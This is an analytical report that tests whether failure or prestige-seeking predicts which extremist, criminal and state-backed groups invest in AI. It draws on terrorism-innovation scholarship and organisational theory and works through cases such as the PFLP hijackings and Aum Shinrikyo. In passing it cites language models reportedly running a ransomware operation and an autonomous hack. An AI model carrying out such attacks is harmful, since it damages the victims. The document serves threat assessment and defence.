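# Whether strategic frustration predicts which malicious groups invest in AI

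## What counts as frustration, innovation and investment in AI

Extremist groups, criminals and government-backed hackers all use artificial intelligence, and most of them use the same chatbots and image generators as everybody else. Some have trained staff to use these tools, while others only type in a question now and then. Intelligence analysts and AI companies can watch only some of these groups closely, so they have to guess which ones will invest more. Research on terrorism might help them predict this. Several scholars have argued that groups adopt new methods mainly when their old ones are failing, or when they want the prestige of being first. Those scholars were thinking of hijackings and chemical weapons, and it isn't yet clear whether the idea applies to AI.

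Governments and AI developers both want to know which malicious groups will invest in AI. In November 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would require homeland security officials to assess the AI risks from terrorist groups every year, Fortune (2025) reported, and lawmakers have heard that the Islamic State and al-Qaida ran workshops to teach supporters to use AI. Developers face the question when they decide whether to release a model that anyone can download. For them, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes six attributes for describing the people they are worried about. One of the earlier profiles it reviews covers an actor's people, expertise, infrastructure, money and time. An analyst can use that profile to identify who could invest in AI, but not who will want to, which a theory of frustration is supposed to predict.

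### Three kinds of actor

Extremist groups want political or religious change, and they need an audience. *The Modern Terrorist Mind-set* (Hoffman, 2006) describes their tactics as shaped by ideology, internal politics and resources, and perhaps most of all by the people they hope to win over. Criminal groups want money. A state-backed actor is a hacking unit, contractor or armed group that a government directs, funds or equips, and the government sets many of its goals. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025), a paper on decoy computer systems, lists the usual goals of government hackers: espionage, theft of intellectual property, disruption of critical infrastructure and influence operations. These hackers may stay hidden inside a network for years.

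These differences matter because failure affects each kind of group differently. A fraud ring knows at once when it earns less. An insurgency can lose ground for a decade while its leaders treat every defeat as a reason to fight harder. A government hacking unit may miss its targets and still get next year's budget, in which case any frustration would be felt by the ministry that pays for it. Some actors belong in two categories. Hezbollah, for example, has its own political aims and an Iranian patron. The theory grew out of the study of extremists, so applying it to criminals or government hackers is already a stretch.

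### What counts as innovation

The usual vocabulary for terrorist innovation comes from the political scientist Martha Crenshaw, whose paper appears in Rasmussen and Hafez's *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (2010), the record of an expert workshop. She counts a new idea as innovation only if the group acts on it, and she distinguishes three types.

Strategic innovation requires both a new goal and a new way of connecting operations to it, so she expects it to be rare. Her examples include the hijackings that the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) began in 1968, which aimed at world opinion instead of Israel's army. Tactical innovation changes weapons, targets or techniques but not the strategy. In the late 1990s, for instance, Hezbollah began filming its attacks on Israeli troops and passing the tapes to television stations, which got round Israeli censorship.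 Organisational innovation changes the group's structure, as when the Irish Republican Army (IRA) rebuilt itself as a small, centralised network of cells between 1976 and 1978.

Crenshaw admits that the three categories overlap. Experts at the workshop placed the PFLP hijackings in all three, since the group also exploited holes in airline security and used German and Japanese nationals. Crenshaw distinguishes innovation from escalation, as does *The slow route to victory*, a doctoral thesis comparing the IRA with the Basque group ETA and Italy's Red Brigades, so a new method need not be more violent. Under this scheme, most uses of AI would be tactical (quicker translation, a synthetic newsreader) or organisational (a new unit). A strategic innovation would require a group to rewrite its goals around what AI makes possible, which is much more demanding.

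In this report, innovation means a group's first use of a method or tool that is new to that group, even if others already use it. This follows *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns* (Dolnik, 2006), which defines innovation as adopting a tactic or technology that the group has not used or considered before. Dolnik also counts improvements to something the group already does, but the first part of his definition is the useful one for AI. Writers on military change tend to reserve the word for things new to the world and treat copying separately. Dolnik found that standard useless for terrorists, because the technologies they use are never completely new. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) applies Dolnik's definition to drones and adds a condition from the researcher Paul Gill, that the group must carry the idea through to use.

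A cell innovates the first time it opens ChatGPT. Because that is a very low bar, this report separates innovation from investment. Investment in AI means committing scarce money, staff or time to it, or giving up some secrecy for it, as opposed to typing questions into a free chatbot. Secrecy is included because the police or an AI company might notice any account, payment or outside trainer.

### Why many scholars call terrorists conservative

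Older scholarship gives little reason to expect malicious groups to invest heavily in a new technology. In *Responding to Terrorism Across the Technological Spectrum*, Hoffman (1994) reviewed international attacks since 1968. Bombings made up 46 percent, attacks on installations 22 percent, hijackings 12 percent, assassinations 6 percent and kidnappings 1 percent, and those shares had hardly changed in a quarter of a century. Of more than 8,000 incidents, only 52 showed any sign of a plot involving chemical, biological or nuclear means. "Radical in their politics, these groups are equally conservative in their operations," he wrote, and he thought they preferred a modest but reliable success to a complicated plan with a bigger payoff. Dolnik's extreme example is 17 November, a Greek left-wing group that relied on the same .45 pistol for all 27 years of its existence.

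Scholars give several reasons why terrorist groups tend not to innovate. Crenshaw cites Ariel Merari, who blamed the rigidity that living in secret forces on an organisation, and J. Bowyer Bell, who thought that people in an armed underground were too busy surviving to plan much. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that a failed experiment embarrasses the group and wastes scarce resources, and that extensive testing gives the security services more chances to find it. The old methods also still work, and guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of attacks in the past decade.

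The percentages can hide innovation. A bomb on a fuse and a bomb that goes off at a set altitude both count as "bombing", so a group could improve greatly without changing the shares. Hoffman acknowledged that terrorists did innovate in hiding and detonating explosives. Researchers writing in Lawfare add that violent groups typically fail with a new technology at first and then get much better, so early failures are a poor guide to later ability. Dolnik's objection is more serious. If terrorists are conservative by nature, it is hard to see why the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo pursued chemical, biological, nuclear and even laser weapons while 17 November kept using the same pistol. Terrorists may be conservative on average, but an analyst deciding which groups to watch needs to know about the exceptions.

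The reasons for caution also apply unevenly to AI. Testing a chatbot carries no risk of an explosion, and a bad answer wastes only a few minutes. The risk of exposure and the shortage of skilled people remain, but they become serious constraints only when a group attempts something ambitious.

### What counts as frustration

"Strategic frustration" does not appear to be an established term. It is a label for related claims about failure, and it means a group's belief that its present methods are not bringing it closer to its goals. Scholars of terrorism use the word "frustration" loosely. One contributor to *Terrorism: What's Coming* wrote that the founders of modern international terrorism shared no cause "beyond frustration borne of failure", while Crenshaw speaks of "failure or frustration" as if the two were much the same. The word covers at least three different things.

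A group can fail to reach its goals even when its attacks succeed. Hoffman (2006) compares a terrorist campaign to a shark that must keep moving or die. He writes that when routine attacks stop building momentum, or other events push the cause out of the news, groups often turn to something more dramatic.

A group can also find its tactics blocked. Dolnik reports that hijacking attempts in the United States fell from 31 to three in the first year after the country introduced airport screening under a 1972 programme. Crenshaw notes that metal detectors also seem to have increased kidnappings and assassinations. A group in this position wants a way around a practical problem, and may still be confident in its strategy.

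Loss of members or money is a different kind of frustration because it gives a group a motive to change but takes away the means. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had been killed, according to Broekaert and Clarke in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. By contrast, al-Qaida's branch in Yemen took up drones in mid-2023 while it was in decline. Dass reports that its leader, Khaled Batarfi, wanted to improve the group's image and keep it alive. But the Houthis, Yemen's Iranian-backed rebels, helped the group obtain the drones, so this case cannot separate the effects of decline, the desire for a better image and outside help.

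The definition also depends on what the group believes, and a group can fail for years without concluding that its methods don't work. According to the account Crenshaw cites, the IRA's leaders were frustrated when the British public was unmoved by their bombing campaign in the 1970s, but they decided that they had not pushed hard enough. Outsiders can rarely see beliefs, so they tend to infer frustration from the aspiration gap, the distance between what a group expected to achieve and what it achieved. Nearly every violent group has had failures, so whichever one adopts AI, someone will be able to find a setback that seems to explain it. A fair test has to identify the frustrated groups before looking at which groups adopted AI.

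### How deeply a group is involved with AI

A scale with five steps helps to keep a stray chatbot query apart from a real commitment.

1. No use of AI. No group can easily be shown to belong here, since not using something leaves no trace, but 17 November with its one model of pistol is the type.
2. Casual use of public tools. Indian investigators allege that a man linked to al-Qaida's South Asian branch consulted ChatGPT and YouTube before a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, according to CSIS.
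3. Guides or training for members. In June 2025 the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan ran advice on chatbots and privacy in its magazine and described AI as a personal religious duty, a claim it soon withdrew, as Broekaert and Clarke recount.
4. Dedicated staff or purpose-built tools. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. They told her that both of its main factions had set up AI units, which ran paid accounts, trained commanders and answered questions from lower ranks who mostly could not use the tools themselves, as reported in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.
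5. Operations that depend on AI, so that they stop if someone takes the model away. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites JadePuffer, from July 2026, as the first documented case in which a language model carried out an entire ransomware operation, meaning extortion by locking up a victim's data.

The steps measure commitment rather than harm. As the Delhi case shows, someone who only dabbles in AI can still be accused of a bombing. The evidence for the steps is also uneven. Juelich's evidence comes from defectors' memories and mostly covers 2023 and 2024, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, so it cannot show what the same factions do now. Still, paid accounts, trainers and rules about who may ask what are hard to explain as curiosity.

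Strategic frustration is meant to explain why a group would put scarce resources into something unproven when guns and bombs are available. Typing a question into a free chatbot takes almost no resources, and both winning and losing groups do it. Finding a frustrated group among the casual users is therefore almost no evidence for the theory, and finding a thriving one is not evidence against it. Guides and training fall somewhere in between, since a magazine column takes an afternoon to write and bringing in trainers from abroad takes much more time and money. The theory applies to groups that commit people and money, as the Islamic State did with drones when it set up a named unit and recruited engineers. Few such cases are on record for AI so far, which leaves little to test the theory on.

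Operations that depend on AI, at the top of the scale, would until recently have required the largest investment, but this may no longer be true. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* mentions an attack on Thailand's finance ministry in which the hacking ran autonomously on open-source software. If anyone can download the tools, an operation can depend completely on AI and still cost its owner very little. It therefore helps to assess how much a group relies on AI separately from how much it gave up to do so.

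Four views compete to explain which groups invest in AI. The first is that failing groups innovate most, because strategic frustration makes them willing to gamble on something new. The second is that prestige-seeking matters most, meaning the wish to be seen as advanced, feared or first, apart from any practical gain. ICSR's *Understanding Salafi‑Jihadist Attitudes Towards Innovation* (2021) expresses this view when it says of the Islamic State's drones that "the mere use of the technology has value as propaganda". The third is that new methods go to groups with enough adoption capacity (the money, skills and flexibility that a method demands) and with links to others who already use it. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz developed this view from the spread of suicide bombing. The fourth is that the technology matters more than the group, and that cheap, simple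 and widely sold tools will spread to almost anyone, frustrated or not.

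## The view that failing groups innovate most

The first view, that failing groups innovate most, is also the most intuitive. A group whose methods work has little reason to change them, and one that keeps failing has less to lose by trying something new. Two bodies of research that developed mostly separately support this view, one on how firms react to bad results and one on what terrorist groups did after a defeat.

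### How failure starts a search

Richard Cyert and James March set out the business version in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They argued that managers have limited time, so instead of constantly looking for the best option, they settle on an acceptable level of performance and leave things alone while results stay above it. When results fall below that level, managers see a problem and look for new methods. They look first near the problem and near what they already do, search more widely only if that fails, and stop once they find something that seems good enough. This is problem-driven search, which Cyert and March called "problemistic search".

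The acceptable level is the aspiration level, and it comes from experience. In the full theory an organisation has three reference points, which Luo and Shinkle (2024) list as its previous aspiration, its own past performance and the performance of its peers. A simpler version leaves out the first and takes a weighted average of the other two:

aspiration level = w × own past result + (1 − w) × peers' result

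Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the organisation puts on its own past. The aspiration gap is the aspiration level minus the present result, and the theory predicts that the organisation searches more as the gap grows.

Suppose 40% of a ransomware crew's victims paid last year, against 30% for rival crews. If the crew gives the two figures equal weight, its aspiration level is 35%. If only 25% of its victims pay this year, the crew is 10 percentage points short and should start looking for something new. At 36%, it would still be above its aspiration level and would carry on as before, although it would be earning less than last year.

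If the crew changes nothing and 25% of victims pay again next year, its own past result is now 25%. With its peers still at 30%, its aspiration level drops to 27.5% and the gap shrinks to 2.5 points, although the crew is earning no more than before. Organisations can get used to failing in this way. If this arithmetic is roughly right, a group is most likely to innovate soon after its results drop, and a movement that has been losing for twenty years may be less frustrated than one that has just had its first bad year.

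The answer also depends on how much weight a group gives to its own past and to its rivals. The gap is 15 points if a crew looks only at its past and 5 if it looks only at its rivals. *Comparison of Alternative Measures of Organizational Aspirations* notes that researchers measure firms' aspirations in different ways, and takes this as a sign of how poorly the field understands them. This is a problem even for companies that publish accounts. With a clandestine group, outsiders would be guessing at the weights and often at the results as well.

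The theory went largely untested for thirty years. According to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), that changed in 1993, when Henrich Greve looked at data on American radio stations that he had collected for an unrelated dissertation. He saw that he could link a station's decision to change its format to how its audience share compared with its aspirations. He later studied shipbuilders. In *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* (2003), Greve distinguished two effects of poor results. Firms spend more on research, and their managers become more willing to risk launching what the research produces. Greve's *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm* (2003) applied the same reasoning to shipbuilders' spending on production assets.

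The two steps correspond quite well to trying AI and investing in it. Failure has to make a group's leaders more willing to take risks, as well as more curious, before they commit staff and money. But in Greve's model, firms with money to spare also do more research, so a group might also look into AI because it is thriving.

The usual explanation for why failure would make a group more willing to gamble comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In experiments published in 1979, they offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses more on average (3,200), but 92% of people took it. When the losses were changed to gains, 80% preferred the certain 3,000. A group below its aspiration level may see itself as already losing, and so see a risky new method as a chance to get back to even. Applying these results to organisations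 is an analogy, since the subjects were individuals choosing between imaginary sums at known odds, and a commander deciding whether to set up an AI unit doesn't know the odds.

### The 2010 workshop

Terrorism scholars reached a similar conclusion from case studies. In August 2010, experts met in Monterey, California, to work out why terrorists innovate, at a workshop that a Pentagon agency funded and Rasmussen and Hafez documented. The experts studied seven attacks or campaigns, in most cases with two specialists working independently. The table lists the setbacks and pressures the specialists identified in each case, along with other factors that may have helped the groups innovate.

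| Case | Setback or pressure beforehand | What else was present |
|---|---|---|
| PFLP hijackings, 1968–70 | Arab defeat in 1967; Israel had curbed border raids | An inventive head of operations; rival groups; lax airline security |
| ETA's killing of Spain's prime minister, 1973 | Repression under Franco | A precise tip about the victim's routine |
| IRA's attempt on Margaret Thatcher, 1984 | Defeat in the 1981 hunger strike | Fifteen years of experience; supplies from Libya |
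| Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo, 1995 | Election defeat; an approaching police raid | About $1 billion; trained scientists |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Anger at gun laws and at two deadly federal sieges | An older plot against the same building |
| Al-Qaida's attacks of 11 September 2001 | Expulsion from Sudan under American and Saudi pressure | Osama bin Laden's money; a planner with an idea to sell |
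| London bombings, 2005 | Al-Qaida could not easily send its own militants abroad | British recruits who could travel to Pakistan and back |

The participants agreed that terrorists usually innovate to solve a problem, such as a new security measure or a strategy that has stopped working. Almost all the presenters said innovation had been a response to something a government did. They gave much less weight to state sponsors, safe havens and competition between groups, which mattered in some cases but not reliably. Dolnik partly disagreed, pointing to groups that innovated for emotional or symbolic reasons.

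This supports the view less strongly than it sounds, because "problem" is a broad term. Al-Qaida's problem before the London bombings was that its people couldn't get through. That is a blocked tactic, and its leaders may still have believed in their strategy. Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, had a grievance against the federal government rather than a failing method. Only the PFLP and Aum Shinrikyo clearly fit a strict definition of strategic frustration, with the IRA as a possible third.

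The 11 September attacks raise a different difficulty. In *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation*, Assaf Moghadam stresses how much of the plan came from below al-Qaida's leadership. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had worked for years on attacks against airliners, and he was not formally a member of al-Qaida when he first brought the idea to bin Laden. The leaders' frustration may help explain why they approved the plan, but it doesn't explain where the plan came from.

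The biggest weakness is the choice of cases. The organisers acknowledged that they picked all seven because innovation had occurred, explaining that they wanted to build a theory rather than test one. Participants in the workshop's closing discussion conceded that the same factors "could well be present in other cases that did not produce innovation."

Studying only the groups that innovate can make failure seem to predict innovation when it does not. Suppose that 100 armed groups are active in some year, that 90 of them have had a serious setback, and that ten innovate, nine of which are among the 90. A researcher who studies only the ten innovators will find that 90% of them were failing. But 10% of the failing groups innovated (nine of 90), and so did 10% of the successful groups (one of ten), so knowing that a group was failing would not help predict whether it would innovate. The example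 may be close to reality, since most armed groups are failing at something most of the time.

### The PFLP after the 1967 war

The hijackings are probably the best evidence for the view, because someone inside the group is on record complaining that the old method had failed. After Israel won the Six-Day War in June 1967, Palestinian groups gave up hope that Arab armies would win their struggle for them, and many turned to guerrilla raids. In his chapter for Rasmussen and Hafez, the Israeli researcher Yoram Schweitzer writes that the raids went badly because the West Bank was poor ground for them, neighbouring governments would not help, and Israel responded effectively.

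At a meeting of the PFLP's leaders that year, Wadi Haddad, the head of its military wing, called sending men and weapons across the Jordan "a waste of time and effort". He wanted a few spectacular operations that would make the world ask who the Palestinians were. In July 1968 members of his new special unit hijacked an Israeli airliner flying from Rome to Tel Aviv and diverted it to Algeria. The crisis lasted until September.

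This is close to a textbook case of problem-driven search, since the group fell short, a leader blamed the method, and the group adopted a new one. But Haddad's words come from a memoir published in 1995, and people who recall a successful decision decades later tend to make it sound more reasoned than it was. George Habash, the group's leader, remembered a different starting point. In an interview that Crenshaw cites, he said that Palestinian professors had urged the PFLP to draw attention to Israel's nuclear capability, and that Haddad thought of hijacking while the two men were considering how to wake up world opinion. The PFLP was also competing for resources with larger Palestinian groups, so it had reasons to stand out that were unrelated to the failure of raids.

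The theory fits the next two years less well. The hijackings brought the PFLP attention and popularity, and in 1969 it accepted Iraqi and Soviet sponsorship and nearly tripled in size. Under the theory, a group that is beating its expectations should search less. Instead, in September 1970, the PFLP carried out its most ambitious operation, hijacking several airliners and blowing them up in front of the press after removing the hostages. The consequences were severe, including harsh reprisals from Jordan. The theory implies that this setback should have led the group to search more, but Habash cut back international operations, and Haddad eventually left with his unit.

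A defender of the theory could argue that success had raised the PFLP's aspirations, so by 1970 it was falling short of a more ambitious target. This is possible and fits the formula, but unless someone had estimated the new target in advance, the same argument could be used to explain any innovation by any successful group.

### Aum Shinrikyo after the 1990 election

Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, had wanted political power since childhood. In February 1990 he and some of his followers ran for parliament. The campaign cost $7 million, according to Dolnik's chapter in Rasmussen and Hafez. Aum won 1,783 votes in a district with 500,000 voters, more than 1,800 of whom belonged to the cult. Members began to leave, and money ran short. By April, according to Crenshaw, the cult had begun research into weapons that could kill on a large scale, and Asahara was telling his closest followers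 to prepare for a war in which millions would die. Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, also considers Aum's failure to attract the following Asahara wanted a significant factor in its turn to violence.

Aum's first attempt at a mass attack, in 1990, harmed nobody. But a conference it had organised to get its members out of the way attracted hundreds of recruits and a lot of money. Dolnik writes that for the next two years Aum was richer than ever and that its preparations for the end of the world took second place. The search slowed when the pressure eased, as Cyert and March would have expected.

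By early 1993 Asahara had returned to his prophecies and Aum was working on several weapons at once. Dolnik doesn't identify any new defeat that prompted this. In March 1995 the cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed a dozen people, one day before police were due to raid its buildings. The timing reflects the immediate threat of the raid rather than disappointment about an election five years earlier.

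Aum was already violent before its election defeat. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto, who represented people with complaints against Aum, disappeared with his wife and infant son in November 1989, three months before the vote. Cult members later confessed to killing the family on Asahara's orders. The election can help explain why Aum changed the scale of its violence and its choice of weapons, but not why it was willing to kill.

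Asahara also fits the prestige view. He was fascinated by futuristic weapons and wanted people to remember him forever, and at the workshop Dolnik attributed the cult's innovation entirely to its leader and ideology. In every election, some party spends too much and is humiliated. Other parties in that position don't start weapons programmes, so losing doesn't explain why Aum did.

### Groups that failed and kept their methods

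Crenshaw's own paper for the workshop contains the best argument against the view. Drawing on the study of military innovation, she argues that an organisation learns from defeat only what not to do, and even that not very clearly.

Her first example is the IRA's decision in the 1970s to respond to the British public's indifference by attacking more civilian targets in Britain, which made the public more indifferent still. After British forces found ways to counter its car bombs, the IRA became more careful but did not change its targets, according to one historian she cites.

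Her second example is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing group, apparently knew that killing ordinary people cost them support. In January 1979 they nevertheless killed a worker who had reported a colleague for distributing their propaganda. Mass protests followed, and the killing did enormous damage to their cause.

The Palestinian groups come closest to a controlled comparison, since all faced the same defeat in 1967. Only the PFLP thought of hijacking. Fatah, the largest faction, and the Democratic Front, a PFLP splinter, accepted attacks on Israeli civilians but criticised the hijackings. Fatah did later take up international attacks for a while. If failure alone caused innovation, the three groups should have responded more similarly.

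One reply is that the groups shared the defeat but had different aspiration gaps. A group's aspiration level depends partly on its peers, so a small faction that compared itself with Fatah fell further short of its aspirations than Fatah did. Fatah also changed tactics after a defeat of its own, in the Jordanian civil war of 1970–71. Salah Khalaf, a senior Fatah figure who lost his responsibilities after that defeat, planned the attack on Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on aspiration gaps that nobody has measured. It also brings in rivalry and personal ambition, which aren't the same as frustration.

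How leaders explain a failure seems to matter as much as the failure. Leaders who blame a lack of effort will do more of the same, as the IRA did, while those who blame the method may look for another, as Haddad did. But these explanations aren't a reliable guide, because Aum's leaders blamed the Japanese government for their election defeat and still looked for new weapons.

The IRA did innovate under more practical pressure. It moved to small cells after an internal report warned that the security services were infiltrating it and that members were giving information away under interrogation. Crenshaw concludes that new technology and governments' defensive measures contribute most to tactical and organisational innovation. Most uses of AI are innovations of these types, so a group facing a specific obstacle may be more likely to invest in AI than one that is losing its war in general.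 For example, an insurgency whose propaganda accounts keep disappearing has a clear reason to try tools that produce more propaganda faster.

The idea of problem-driven search supports the same prediction and makes it more specific. Organisations look for solutions near the problem first, so a frustrated group should use AI on the task that is going badly. If a crew with a falling payment rate invests in AI for recruitment, which was going fine, frustration probably isn't the reason.

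### When failure makes groups more cautious

A rival theory predicts the opposite response to serious trouble. In 1981 the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that severe threat makes individuals, groups and organisations rigid. People under threat take in less information and rely more on what they already believe, while control moves to a few people at the top. The organisation then falls back on its most familiar routines. Staw and his colleagues thought this could be useful when the threat was familiar, because the old routine might be what was needed. It is harmful when conditions have changed and the old routine no longer works.

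There are good reasons to expect threat rigidity in an underground group. Its members already live in secrecy with few outside contacts, so a wave of arrests would cut off still more information. Any newcomer may be an informer, so a leader who has just lost several colleagues is unlikely to welcome an outside technical trainer.

Evidence from firms doesn't settle which theory is right. *Cost reduction vs innovative search in R&D* found that the better firms did compared with their peers, the more they spent on research. This is the reverse of Greve's prediction, and the explanation is that weaker firms cut research to save money. Chen, in *Firms' technological search behaviors*, tried to reconcile threat rigidity with problem-driven search using the research budgets of American manufacturers from 1980 to 2001, and treated past performance, aspirations and spare resources together as influences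 on how hard firms searched. A review of 113 studies, *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), reports that results vary and sometimes conflict, and argues that much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of feedback, the kind of action and the surrounding conditions. So even in business, failing organisations innovate only under some conditions.

In a 1992 paper, March and Zur Shapira offered a way to reconcile the two theories. They proposed that decision makers can focus on either their aspiration level, or target, or the point at which the organisation ceases to exist. Those who are below target and focused on it will take risks to reach it, while those focused on extinction will avoid any risk that might bring it on. As results get worse, attention tends to shift from the target to extinction.

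This suggests that innovation would be low when a group is doing well, highest at moderate failure, and low again when the group is struggling to survive. If 36% of victims paid, the invented ransomware crew would carry on as usual. At 25%, it would be dissatisfied but still able to pay for experiments. At 5%, it couldn't pay its members, and would probably return to whatever last brought in money or break up.

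A hump-shaped relationship between frustration and innovation is plausible, and it would explain why both the PFLP in 1967 and the IRA in the 1970s look like typical failing groups. But outsiders can't observe what a group is paying attention to, so an analyst can always say afterwards that a group that innovated was thinking about its target and that one that didn't was thinking about survival. Al-Qaida's Yemen branch, which took up drones while in decline, could be placed on either side of the peak. The relationship can't predict which groups will innovate unless analysts specify in advance where the peak is.

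The peak may come early for small organisations. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry*, noted that evidence of risk-taking below the aspiration level was relatively rare, partly because most studies had averaged over good and bad performance. They found that small shipbuilders took fewer risks when they fell below their aspirations, while large ones took about as many as before or more. A bad year can threaten a small firm's survival. Most extremist cells and criminal crews are smaller and more fragile than a shipyard. If they behave similarly, many would become cautious at the first serious setback, and only the larger organisations would keep taking risks.

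### What nobody has measured

No study of armed groups appears to have measured an aspiration gap and tested whether it predicted later innovation, let alone whether innovation rises and then falls as the gap widens. The closest is Dolnik's comparison of several groups, which found that urgency was associated with escalation but not with innovation. The workshop recommended studying innovations that failed or that other groups never adopted. Such studies would reduce selection bias, but they wouldn't show what the groups had expected to achieve.

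A proper test would need a group's goals from before the event, its results, and a list of comparable groups that includes those that didn't innovate. Insurgents' goals are the hardest of these to establish because leaders exaggerate in public, they often have several goals at once, and an attack that kills many people can be a success for the military wing and a disaster for recruitment. Captured documents might show what leaders expected, but they usually turn up years later and cover only groups that were raided. Groups that tried a risky innovation and collapsed are also less likely to leave a record than groups that tried one and survived, which would make desperate innovation look more successful than it is.

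Criminal groups are a more promising test case. The theory of problem-driven search was developed to explain businesses, and a ransomware crew is a kind of business, with income that outsiders can partly trace and rivals that it watches closely. A researcher could estimate each crew's payment rate for one year, calculate the gap between performance and aspiration using several different weights, and see which crews committed money or staff to AI the next year. The estimates would be rough, but the researcher could make them before looking at which crews had adopted AI.

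## The view that prestige-seeking groups innovate most

Some groups adopt a new method while the old one still works, and a few switch to one that works worse. Failure of the old method doesn't explain either choice very well. The second view attributes both to prestige-seeking. Most of the evidence for it comes from Dolnik's 2006 doctoral thesis, published as a book in 2007. He asked which groups might kill thousands of people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and concluded that the ones to worry about are those fascinated by the technology itself.

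### Three motives that are easy to confuse

Expressive attachment is Dolnik's term for a group's emotional or symbolic fascination with a weapon, a tactic or innovation itself. It often starts with the leader. It doesn't need an audience, so a group could act on it in secret.

Outbidding means escalating or innovating to win supporters from rival groups. It requires rivals and a public whose support is worth having. Political scientists first used the word for politicians who take increasingly extreme positions to outdo each other, as Phillips explains in *Terrorist Organizational Dynamics* (2019). Conflict researchers later applied it to violence.

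A group can also use a technology as propaganda, because owning it looks impressive. Even a group without rivals may want to frighten its enemy, attract a sponsor or raise its members' morale.

Any of these motives could explain the same purchase. Suppose an insurgent group pays a programmer for a year to build AI tools. If its leader is fascinated by AI, he will probably keep paying even if the tools disappoint, and will fund some that outsiders never see. If the group is outbidding a rival, its spending should rise after the rival succeeds and fall when the rival collapses. If it wants propaganda, it will publicize the hire.

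### Dolnik's comparison of four groups

Dolnik used what the political scientist Alexander George called structured, focused comparison. The researcher asks the same questions about every case, so that differences in the answers can help explain differences in the outcomes. Dolnik picked four groups that ranged from very innovative to very conservative and rated each on its tactics and its technology.

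Aum Shinrikyo scored extremely high on technology and low on tactics. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine – General Command (PFLP-GC), a splinter from the PFLP, scored very high on both. Riyadus-Salikhin, a Chechen battalion that Shamil Basayev founded in 2002, scored very high on tactics and low on technology. The control, the Greek group 17 November, scored low on tactics and very low on technology.

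He then looked at ten factors that might explain the ratings. He also lists an eleventh, the complexity of the technology, but this affects whether an innovation works more than whether a group tries it.

| Possible driver | What Dolnik expected | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology and strategy | Groups with definite goals and a timetable innovate more | Held in all four cases, but urgency alone predicted only escalation |
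| Conditions of the fight | Guerrillas with a safe haven innovate more than urban cells | Held in part; Aum had no war to fight |
| Countermeasures | Groups innovate when the state blocks their methods | Held in three cases; nobody was blocking Aum |
| Choice of targets | Groups that kill indiscriminately innovate more | Held in all four, but not for several other groups |
| Attachment | Fascination with sophisticated weapons, or with innovation, leads to innovation | Held in all four; the strongest predictor |
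| Leadership and structure | Groups with an undisputed leader innovate successfully if the leader wants to | Held in all four; evidence on internal disputes was mixed |
| Relations with other groups | Rivalry leads to innovation | Not confirmed; clear only for the PFLP-GC |
| Resources | Money, sponsors and skilled members lead to innovation | Held in all four; skill mattered more than money or size |
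| Openness to new ideas | Democratic, risk-tolerant groups that know modern technology innovate more | Limited support; the innovators were autocratic |
| Durability | Groups that last longer innovate more | Irrelevant in all four |

Groups in a hurry to win usually escalated with the weapons they already had, by attacking more often, hitting harder or becoming willing to kill a wider range of people. This counts against the view that failing groups innovate most.

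In Dolnik's final theory, a group may innovate when its ideology or strategy calls for more destructive means, a rival appears, a government blocks its old methods, or it happens to acquire a new weapon or expert. Most groups meet at least one of these conditions. He argues that groups without an expressive attachment then adjust their routine, find easier targets or attack more often, while those with one may try something radically new. On this account, failure would give a group a reason to change, and attachment would influence what it changed to. This might explain why only the PFLP turned to hijacking after the 1967 war, although that would require evidence that Wadi Haddad was already fascinated by such operations.

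The leader matters because fascination achieves little unless someone who can spend the group's money shares it. All four groups had an undisputed leader, and in three of them the leader wanted novelty. Dolnik had expected groups that let members suggest ideas to innovate more, but Aum punished dissent and innovated constantly, while 17 November, whose members were friends and relatives, hardly changed. Total obedience has a drawback, though. Dolnik suspects that Aum's scientists were too anxious to please Shoko Asahara to tell him when an idea was technically hopeless.

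### The PFLP-GC and its rivals

Ahmed Jibril left the PFLP in 1968 with a few hundred fighters, a tiny budget and no foreign backer. Several larger Palestinian groups already had almost the same enemy, goals and ideology. Jibril never had a clear idea of what a Palestinian state should be, and he adapted his beliefs to suit whoever might pay him. He was a Marxist while the Soviet bloc gave generous support. When that support shrank around 1989, he became an observant Muslim and pledged to kill the novelist Salman Rushdie. Dolnik argues that spectacular operations were the only way left for his group to set itself apart.

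In 1970 the PFLP-GC became the first group to attack airliners with bombs built to go off at altitude. Its leader, Jibril, had enjoyed tinkering with gadgets since his youth and had allegedly registered patents in Damascus. He gave his force uniforms, parades and a mechanised division, though it never had more than about 500 fighters. Dolnik therefore finds two of the prestige motives in the group, the leader's attachment to innovation itself and a small group's need for an identity.

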